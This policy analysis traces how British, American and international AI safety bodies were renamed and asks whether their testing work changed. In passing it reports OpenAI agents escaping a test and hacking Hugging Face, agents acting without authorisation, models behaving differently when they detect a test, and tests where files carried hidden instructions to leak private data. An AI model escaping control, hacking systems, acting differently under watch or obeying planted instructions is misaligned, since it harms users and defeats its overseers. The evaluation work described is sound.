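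The new name may have helped the institute survive. Three prime ministers from two parties have supported it, and a government keen on growth in 2025 might have found a "safety" institute easier to cut or merge. But the institute's flat budget that year suggests that the new name did no more than help it survive. Its reputation seems to come mainly from its test results and the quality of the people it hired, and it had begun to build up both before the renaming.

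The harms were also modest, though they fell on particular people. Researchers who study discrimination lost a possible ally with early access to the most powerful models. Critics gained an easy criticism, and some observers thought the institute worked only on hacking. The institute seems to have dealt with the problem by using both "safety" and "security". On its home page, it describes making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and White, writing for Anthropic, said the joint work concerned the "safety and security" of the company's models.

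### Records that would settle the question

The most useful missing record is the institute's spending by team for each year since 2023. The published budget is a single figure. If the share for alignment and autonomy stayed level or rose after February 2025, it would be very hard to argue, as critics do, that safety work gave way to security. If the share fell sharply while papers kept appearing, the critics would be right, and the papers would be the last results of older projects.

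A list of projects open in January 2025, with the date of and reason for any closures, would show how much work on bias the exclusion stopped, which might be one small project or a whole team's work. A count of unpublished reports by subject would help test Khlaaf and West's fear of secrecy, because a body can keep publishing on every topic while sending a growing share of its findings only to ministers and intelligence agencies.

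None of these would reveal why Kyle chose the word. Finding out would require the advice officials gave him before the Munich speech, earlier drafts of the announcement and any correspondence with Washington about it. A draft from the autumn of 2024 with "security" already in the title would support the view that the name described the work. The signalling view would be more likely if a note from the days after Trump's inauguration recommended the change to help relations with America. Anyone can request these papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can withhold them if their release might harm international relations or if they concern policymaking. Otherwise they should reach the National Archives in about 2045.

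## What the US centre did under its three names

The US centre's two renamings had such different causes that they need to be assessed separately. In June 2025, Lutnick gave the body a new name and a new list of tasks on the same day. In the autumn of 2026, it got a third name because Trump had told the whole executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Between those dates, the White House restricted what the centre could publish and became involved in running it, without changing its name.

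### The mission before and after June 2025

In March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said it would help reduce the risks of AI models. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she stressed watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognise it. The institute was also talking to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. Biden's national security memorandum that October set a tougher programme. He wanted to know whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other dangerous models.

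The table compares Lutnick's six tasks with the institute's position in 2024 and with the wording on NIST's website in November 2026.

| Task in June 2025 | Position in 2024 | Wording in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Draft guidance on the misuse of models | "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory |
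| Sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | "SI" replaces "AI" |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition | Tests of American models | "SI" replaces "AI" |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No counterpart | "SI" replaces "AI" |
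| Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | A joint task force with several of them | No change |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards | Cooperation with allies | "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory |

Most of what Lutnick added concerns other countries. The centre now had to examine rivals' systems for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in), track who was ahead in AI and argue against foreign rules. The 2024 aim of a level playing field had given way to what the US Department of Commerce called "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". These additions were a real change to the centre's mandate, made the same day it was renamed, and they are the best American evidence for the view that the mission changed.

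Watermarking and tests of what models might do on their own disappeared from the list. Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. An American model with a hidden aim could do its users just as much harm, but none of the six tasks clearly covers that risk.

Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks, biological dangers and chemical weapons. The risks that testers can demonstrate change as the models do. In 2025 the instruction seemed to exclude speculative dangers, most obviously loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which clearly demonstrated that risk. By October the centre was publishing advice on such incidents, without anyone needing to amend Lutnick's list.

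Officials had reportedly removed "safety" from the institute's research agreement with its partners three months before they removed it from the institute's name. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new version of the agreement for members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and charities that helped with its work, no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills that members might contribute. It also asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The report is plausible, since it matches what Vance had said in Paris a month before. The new wording is weaker evidence of a change in the research itself, because the consortium's later task groups still included ones on risks and bias.

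### Agreements with AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to evaluations while the body was still the AI Safety Institute, and neither appears to have withdrawn after Lutnick renamed it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, when the name no longer included "safety". That brought the number of leading developers to at least five and gave the centre its widest access to unreleased models.

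The newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models* lists cyber-attacks, biological dangers and chemical weapons as the subjects of the new tests, the same three that Lutnick had named. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security task force, which the centre runs with other agencies, would carry out the tests. The article calls the task force new, but the institute had founded it in November 2024. This part of the work therefore had the same subjects and the same task force under both names.

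The administration did not publish the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a model that did badly. The announcement would read the same whether a company handed over a model for a month with its safeguards removed or for an afternoon with all of them on. The number of agreements before and after the renaming therefore shows that companies were willing to deal with the centre, but not how closely it examined their models.

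The companies seem to have valued the arrangement. OpenAI called for a stronger centre at the start of June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A company may well prefer one technically competent office to several agencies with different demands, particularly if that office can't block its releases.

The centre also made agreements that had little to do with dangerous models. NIST lists one with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when federal bodies buy AI through a service called USAi. Another is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. The purchasing work fits the priority the centre had given since March to spreading the use of AI, and is what one would expect from a centre for "standards and innovation". It is also modestly useful for safety, because an agency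 that tests a product before buying it may avoid a bad one.

### Tests of Chinese models

The centre's published evaluations changed more than its agreements did. In late 2024 the institute reported on unreleased American models that it had tested with its British counterpart. NIST's list of evaluations is incomplete, but every evaluation of a particular model on it since June 2025 has been of a Chinese model. The list begins with several DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November 2025 and found that model to be the most capable yet from a Chinese company.

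In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, but about eight months behind the best American models.

To compare models in this way, the centre combines their results on many tasks into a single score. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, just as it means ten times the odds of winning a game in chess ratings. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model rated 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them. The centre can then look up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score, and express the gap in months.

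NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the method to a model that came out in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and at hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. It would help develop cyber-attacks, and it refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models it was compared with. But it seemed harder than other Chinese open models to trick with clever prompts, or to hijack by hiding instructions in material it read. The centre added that such safeguards offer limited protection, because people who run an open model on their own computers can get around them.

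These are ordinary subjects for an AI safety institute. A laboratory that wanted to know whether an American model would help with a biological weapon could ask it the same questions. The report called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in the world at its release, so it wasn't simply propaganda. The change was in which models' results the public could read.

There are innocent reasons for the centre to focus its published evaluations on Chinese models. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it without permission, while an American company that lends the centre an unreleased model will expect some confidentiality. But the institute did publish results for American models in 2024. Since the renaming, American models have appeared in the centre's evaluations mainly for comparison with Chinese models, which perform worse. NIST's list also includes a note on the centre's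 work with American developers, but it describes a collaboration, not an evaluation.

This made published testing useful in commercial competition. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the centre for that benefit in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), writing that its work on DeepSeek helped businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Although the centre's name no longer included "safety", Budd still used "unsafe" to describe what its tests had found.

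### From misuse to measurement and incidents

The institute's guidance focused on deliberate harm well before the word "safety" was removed from its name. Its main draft in 2024 was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. SIIA, a trade association for information companies, commented on the draft in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), and the institute later issued a second draft. As this field defines the terms, misuse is as much a security problem as a safety one. This gives the descriptive view some support in the American case, although Lutnick didn't choose the word "security" for the new name.

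Most of the guidance from the CAISI period was about how to test. NIST sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, about making automated tests valid, open and repeatable. A companion document on statistics advised evaluators to explicitly choose a statistical model before analysing their results.

For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If only those 100 questions matter, its accuracy is 80%. If they are a sample of thousands of similar questions, its accuracy on the full set could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and another model that scored 85% might be no better. A third document reviewed how people monitor AI systems after release.

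None of this work depends on whether the danger is an accident or an attack, so the old name would have suited it as well as the new one. It fits "standards" rather better than the 2024 draft did, so one could say that the centre's work came to match its second name. But a testing body with a small budget might have turned to methods whatever it was called, because it can give good methods to everyone without testing each model itself.

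Work on incidents also began under the second name. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on what to do when AI systems go wrong. Raunak and Cihon (2026) took their brief for the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, from Trump's AI Action Plan, which asked the government to prepare for failures that might affect critical services. Cihon worked at the centre and Raunak at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The summary in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts both attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as incidents, which covers both sides of the old distinction between safety and security.

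In October the centre followed this with advice on incidents during the training and evaluation of models, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped. Its partners were the cyber-security agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. In *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, Townsend (2026) counted ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. AI agents acting without authorisation were a standard example of a safety problem long before any intelligence agency took an interest, and the centre, under its third name, was now working on that problem with the NSA.

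In its draft of 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The obvious use for such a measurement is to find out whether a novice can do something dangerous with a chatbot that they couldn't do with a search engine. This extra ability is one of the things that makes misuse dangerous, so the centre, now under its third name, was returning to the subject of 2024, when its main concern had been how developers should manage misuse.

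### "Super Intelligence" in the rest of government

Trump disliked the word "artificial" more than a year before the centre got its third name. Hendrix traces this to the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, when Trump said the technology wasn't artificial but "pure genius" and asked for a new term. Seven weeks earlier, Lutnick had put "AI" in the centre's second name. In December Trump tried out "supreme intelligence".

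The White House's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), is stricter than an ordinary style guide. As Hendrix quotes it, the executive branch must use the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and "will not acknowledge" the old one in any applicable setting. A State Department official had already told American diplomats to change every reference in their documents and positions.

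Agencies complied quickly. By the day after the order, the web page on artificial intelligence that NIST had maintained since 2017 was titled *Super intelligence*, though a hidden description of the picture at the top still mentioned "areas of AI". The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university research, now describes its work in the field under the heading NSF's *Super Intelligence*. The NSA (2026) announced the October advice on incidents in the name of its Super Intelligence Security Center.

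Officials also applied the term to the past. The May 2026 workshop on "AI incident management" became a workshop on "SI incident management" in NIST's November report. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order about exporting American technology under the heading "The American SI Stack". A week after the workshop report, NIST (2026) issued a new draft of its guide to attacks on machine learning, which now refers to "Agentic SI Systems". The centre's earlier guidance belonged to a series labelled "NIST AI", but the autumn drafts have numbers beginning with 2400.

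A few people outside government have tried to give the new term a distinct meaning. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI programme in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond argued that "artificial intelligence" covers everything down to chess engines and spam filters, whereas super intelligence means persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several ways. Had the government used his definition, the centre's mandate would have shrunk to a few of the most powerful systems, but the order applies the term to spam filters too.

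The centre's own mission text changed only in vocabulary, except that it no longer refers to the Information Technology Laboratory. The "NIST staff" mentioned on NIST's page may include people from that laboratory, so removing the references probably gives the centre only slightly more freedom to choose whom it works with. NIST may have removed them before September.

None of the three interpretations fits the third name well. The name did not mark a new mission, and "super intelligence" is a worse description of most of the systems it covers. Adopting the president's word was a signal of sorts, but it was meant to show loyalty to the president, and other agencies did the same.

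### Limits on publication

The larger changes of 2026 began on 2 June, four months before the centre took its third name, when Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that developers may choose to show the government certain new models up to 30 days before they give other partners access. Gizmodo noted that an earlier draft had called for 90 days. The order made national security agencies responsible for the evaluation system.

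According to Senator Budd's letter, the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA would run "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, and decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the results. Lutnick's list had given the centre the lead on unclassified tests, so it formally lost nothing, but the tests that mattered most to the White House now belonged to other agencies. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, wrote that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing.

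The same report revealed that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. They worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share the results inside government.

Officials can have good reasons to keep such results secret. A report on how a model broke into a network may help the next attacker, and criminals can use even a bare score to choose a model. But secrecy also protects a company whose model did badly and the officials who let the company sell it. Budd accepted that some vulnerabilities should stay secret, but on 30 June asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd believes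 published findings help other researchers and companies build better tests.

The pause is close to what the theory of securitisation predicts. Officials declared a threat to national security, moved the tests into a classified process and published less. The theory fitted poorly in Britain and much better in America, even though the British institute had "security" in its name and the American centre was called "Standards and Innovation". The models' growing abilities probably mattered more than either name.

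### Whether the centre stopped publishing

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Sixteen days later NIST issued the draft on uplift. The centre's other publications after the June pause also seem to contradict the report.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Test of a Chinese model |
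| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Test of a Chinese model |
| After 14 August | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Test of a Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

Taken literally, the sentence was wrong on the day it appeared, because the advice on incidents had come out three weeks earlier. The story later makes the narrower claim that the centre had stopped releasing reports on "how safely certain AI systems were performing", which is easier to reconcile with the record. The draft of 24 November is guidance on how to test models and doesn't assess any of them, so it doesn't show that the centre had resumed its reports. The assessments of Chinese models are also consistent with the claim if "certain AI systems" means American ones.

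One difficulty with that reading is that NIST's list includes no evaluation of a particular American model published since Lutnick renamed the centre, so the White House had little to pause in June 2026. Perhaps the centre was about to publish some. It had just signed up three more companies, and a first report on Mythos would have attracted a great deal of attention. Or the pause may have covered all models at first, and officials relaxed it for Chinese ones in July. Budd's letter, which praised the work on DeepSeek, arrived 17 days before the assessment of GLM-5.2 came out. The letter may have helped, but the centre finished testing that model only on 8 July and may have needed the time.

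The centre most likely kept publishing its methods and results for Chinese models while keeping its results for American models inside the government. This would be an odd policy if the only aim were to deny information to attackers, because anyone could learn from the July report on GLM-5.2 that a free model would help to develop cyber-attacks. The policy makes more sense if officials also wanted to avoid embarrassing American companies or revealing how capable those companies' unreleased models were.

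The Associated Press dated Congress's first questions to August, but Budd had already written in June.

### Directors and reporting lines

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the 2025 renaming "more than cosmetic" because it had moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, but that doesn't explain why Fall left a year later.

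Also around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Reuters, citing The Information's report of 12 October, said three of the centre's leaders would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official reason was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had convinced the White House that the centre's leaders should be closer to where it made decisions on AI. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

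Cairncross helped to stop the centre's public reports in June, and his office was reportedly responsible for the British institute's loss of access to new models in September. The plan to have some of the centre's senior staff report to him followed a month later. These actions suggest that he regards advanced models as national security assets and wants the government to control who learns about them, a view he could act on without changing the centre's name.

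Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Companies may be more willing to respond to an office that reports to the president's advisers, but such an office may also struggle to publish results that the president dislikes.

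The informality is itself a problem, because an agency's formal place in government determines who signs its reports and who must answer to Congress for them. If staff at NIST report to one set of people on paper and another in practice, a committee trying to learn who blocked a report may not know whom to ask. The six tasks on the centre's web page still describe a NIST centre that works with other agencies as a partner.

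### The bill to make the centre permanent

Congress has funded the centre but has not established it in law, so the executive branch can rename, move or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law.

The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress allowed for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed to do its job. He also proposed and withdrew a change to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican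 chairman, supported a higher figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill.

The proposed name would keep the abbreviation CAISI but replace "Standards" with "Security", the word Britain had chosen sixteen months earlier. Members of both parties voted for the bill, so they evidently all found "security" acceptable. This doesn't show that they preferred it to "safety", since they were voting on the whole bill and the article reports no argument about the name. Still, a sponsor who wanted Democratic votes without losing Republican ones had some reason to avoid both "safety" and anything that sounded like a favour to industry.

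Trump's September order has since further complicated the choice. The bill's name for the centre includes "AI", a term the executive branch is no longer supposed to acknowledge. The order applies only as far as the law permits, so a name in a statute would presumably prevail, and NIST might have to rename the centre a third time.

A law would matter more for its effect on the centre's independence. If Congress listed the centre's duties and its place within NIST, the White House would find it harder to move the work elsewhere by an informal request. How much the law protected the centre would depend on its wording, especially whether it required the centre to publish its results. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine the same measure with limits on state AI laws. That could win the centre more supporters or tie it to a much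 more divisive argument.

### What would settle the American case

The best evidence of whether the centre's mission changed would be a list of the American models it has tested since 2024, with the date and subject of each test but not the results. If the centre tested more models after June 2025, and still checked whether they could act on their own, then Lutnick's new list of tasks would have added to its old work without displacing it. If tests of Chinese models took up most of the staff's time, critics would have a strong case that the centre had shifted from its founding purpose of examining dangerous technology to measuring the competition.

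The agreements with the five companies would show how much access the centre gets and whether a company can object to publication. If the 2024 agreements allow such objections, the lack of published American results would look less like a political choice. Comparing the two versions of the consortium agreement would show whether anything else was removed besides the words Wired reported missing.

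The most useful document for understanding the events of 2026 would be the instruction that officials gave the centre around the beginning of June. It should show whether they meant to pause reports on all models or only American ones, and whether they set an end date. Congress could ask the Commerce Department for it. Members of Congress who see the classified benchmarks, however, will probably not be free to say what they found.

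## What the international network did before and after it dropped "safety"

The US centre hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where the international network confirmed its new name. The centre had been the network's first chair a year earlier, when both still had "safety" in their names. The network is a forum for the technical staff of its ten members, so the best way to see whether its work changed is to look at what they did together, mainly testing and writing guidance.

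### The founding statement and the announcement of 2025

The members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 with a short account of its purpose, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). The statement contains the word "safety" 16 times, including the title, and "risks" seven times, but never "measurement". In the UK government press release about the renaming, "safety" appears only twice, both times in the old name, and "risk" and "harm" don't appear. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, instead spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and officials linked trust to faster AI adoption and new jobs.

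These counts exaggerate the change because all ten members agreed on the 2024 statement, while one country's press office wrote the release to attract news coverage. It is fairer to look at what became of each of the four aims from 2024.

| Aim in November 2024 | In the announcement of December 2025 | Work since then |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Capabilities only | Papers by members on how to test and report |
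| Common best practices for testing, possibly with joint tests | The main purpose | A best-practice document, but no published joint test |
| Shared approaches to interpreting tests | Not mentioned | Outside the scope of the best-practice document |
| Help for countries at all levels of development to take part | Not mentioned | Agreement that tests should consider different languages and cultures |

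The main omission is risk reduction. In 2024 the members had said their institutes both studied risks and suggested solutions to them.

Two projects from the launch are also missing. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse and faked identities. Of that money, $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, so part of the funding was in doubt long before the renaming. The fact sheet also describes a joint statement in which the members agreed that risk assessments of advanced AI should be transparent and reproducible, among other things.

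### Three joint tests

The network published three joint tests, all under its old name.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed and one open model in the tests of fraud and leaks |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 in the tests of fraud and leaks |
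| Subjects | Academic knowledge, invented answers, ability in different languages | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

The network's first test was a trial run on a model from Meta, and its subjects had little to do with safety as usually understood. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US ran the test in 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to NIST, the trial also showed that small differences in how testers worked could affect the results.

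The second test had a more obvious connection to safety. Singapore gave two models requests for help with things like money laundering and violent crime, along with some harmless requests. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of the language then checked its judgements. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, was the weakest. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

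The judging model was also unreliable. Adan and colleagues note that it disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. If an institute relies on such a model alone, these errors can hide an unsafe model, which is a good argument for a network that concentrates on measurement.

Britain led a separate set of hacking tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members gave Mistral Large 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, ten times each. It warns against treating any of the results as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release.

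The network's third joint test covered AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) explains that agents bring new risks because people supervise them less. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something criminal, such as find a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an attacker's instruction to send private data elsewhere. In a third group, nobody meant any harm. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

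The third test therefore covered both deliberate and accidental harm. But Seah and colleagues wrote that the results were not the main point, because so little was known about how to test agents. The judging models disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The members were already working mainly on testing methods a year before they put "measurement" and "evaluation" in the name, so in that respect the new name describes the work well. But it doesn't reflect that two of the three tests were about how models might cause harm.

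The tests also show that the members had made only modest progress on including poorer countries by the time that aim disappeared from the announcement. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model in any of the three tests, and Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform. The published reports don't show Canada running any models either, so lack of money may not be the reason, and some members may have preferred to specialise.

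### The Seoul meeting and the best-practice document

The network published its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), credited to the initials of the network's new name, is for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, often with the help of another model.

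Much of the advice is about getting a fair score. For an evaluator with 1,000 questions, the members suggest trying out ideas on a handful, using perhaps 750 to find the instructions and settings that suit the model, and keeping the rest unseen until the final test. Otherwise the evaluator may keep adjusting the instructions until they suit those particular questions, and the score will overstate what the model can do. The members also warn that models may look up the answers online, or may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which is a familiar worry in AI safety.

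The document has a narrower scope than the joint tests did. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, which were central to the second test, and leaves most of the special problems of testing agents, the subject of the third, to other publications. It also excludes studies of uplift and tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. One example, useful but out of place beside the 2024 mission statement, concerns a company that uses AI in hiring and has to decide whether it would rather miss good candidates or interview weak ones.

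The members may have sensibly started with automated tests because new evaluators often try these first. They say they may cover the other kinds later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round will pay particular attention to agents. One document is weak evidence of a lasting retreat from safety, but the evidence will be stronger if the second and third also omit safeguards and harmful behaviour.

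Individual members went further in posts published alongside the document. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking what decision a test would inform. ISED's (Canada) *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommended that evaluators report enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to the British institute's summary, it also recommended withholding details such as data on chemical and biological weapons. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argued for testing whole applications, since those are what people use. The members therefore still addressed harm in their own work, and in the eight points of agreement that AISI published in February 2026. One of those points, learned from the members' joint tests, was that safeguards may work differently in different languages.

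Joint testing seems to have stopped. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. In January 2026 the full reports on the second and third tests were republished under the network's new name. Since adding "measurement" to its name, the network has published a guide to measuring models but no new joint measurements. The new name can't have caused the gap, which began five months before the San Diego meeting, and the members may have run tests without publishing them.

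### Keeping the US in

The signalling view is easy to apply to the network. By December 2025, its two largest members had removed "safety" from their names. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, reported in summer 2025 that those changes had prompted speculation about the network's future. The other members had reason to think the US might leave, and the network would then have lost the government closest to most of the leading AI companies.

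American involvement had fallen sharply. In the autumn of 2024 the US chaired the network, co-hosted its launch and helped to lead the first test. In February 2025, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the institute's technical staff would not go to Paris, where the network presented its second test. The US contributed only some input on that test's hacking results. In July it joined the network's meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, but it took no part in the third test.

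This partly confirms Rost's claim that the US withdrew from joint testing. The US did stop taking part in the group's tests, although it tested a Chinese model with Britain a year later. But it missed only one exercise, and there is no public record of a formal withdrawal.

In December, the US hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name. Two months later, NIST described the event as a success for CAISI, whose work was reflected in the points of agreement, and promised that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". It also credited CAISI with founding the network in 2024, although no body had that name until seven months later. American officials were evidently happy to claim the network under its new name. They might have been less happy to claim a network of "AI safety institutes", but they had attended its July meeting while it still had that name.

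The US has contributed unevenly since then. The best-practice document builds mainly on a draft by NIST, so American ideas about testing have had a large influence on the network. It also refers readers to a joint paper by the British and American bodies on checking test records. But the US didn't help write the posts that accompanied the document, whereas Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union did.

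Nobody has said publicly who proposed the wording. The day before the announcement, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described a draft document that presented the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British announcement used the same word. Officials wrote that the meeting had "confirmed" the change, which suggests that members had settled it beforehand. The US was the host and NIST is a measurement agency, so the new name may well have been an American idea. But Britain announced it and became the network's coordinator at the same time. Opinio Juris had noted a month earlier that the British institute already led or co-led many of the network's activities, so the coordinator role probably formalized work it was already doing.

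A simpler explanation, that the old name had become inaccurate, doesn't account for removing the word "safety" altogether. The network was no longer made up of AI safety institutes. It never entirely had been, so the founding statement also had to refer to "government mandated offices". But the members could have fixed this by calling it the International Network for AI Safety, which would not have required any of them to have "safety" in its own title.

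*Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, advises Europeans who want to work with the US to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, privacy or children's safety instead of "AI safety". It also counts continued membership of the network among American policies that include AI safety measures. The advice shows that informed people believed a change of vocabulary would make cooperation with Washington easier, but it came after the renaming and doesn't show what the members were thinking in San Diego.

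On balance, the new name fairly described work the members were already doing. A wish to keep the US comfortable probably helped make the name attractive, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### The titles of the summits

The major international AI summits dropped "safety" from their names before the network did. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The next three were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026.

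Some observers see these changes as part of the same political movement. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) contrasted the British summit, which focused on safety, with the French one, which focused almost entirely on other topics. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described a shift from risks to benefits in several international forums and attributed it mainly to the Trump administration.

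The Trump administration may explain much of what leaders said in Paris, but it doesn't explain the summit's title. NIST was already calling the coming meeting the AI Action Summit in its account of the network's launch in November 2024, when Biden was still president. The Seoul summit had dropped "safety" from its title six months before that, but governments there still issued a statement on cooperation in AI safety science, which led to the network.

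The hosts' priorities explain the titles better. A government that pays for a summit wants it to address that government's concerns, and has little reason to reuse a predecessor's slogan. India co-hosted the Paris summit (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*) but still chose a different word for its own meeting a year later.

This explanation fits the network less well. A summit lasts a few days and the next host can change the title, whereas the network keeps its name until all ten members agree on another. Six of the ten might have liked "safety" and still accepted its removal to avoid an argument.

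The network had also begun to move away from the summits. Its members held their launch meeting to prepare for the Paris summit and presented their second test there. Since July 2025 they have met alongside major machine learning conferences in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, though they also planned to meet at the Indian summit. The Vancouver meeting took place under the old name, so the members were already spending more of their time with scientists when they added "science" to the title.

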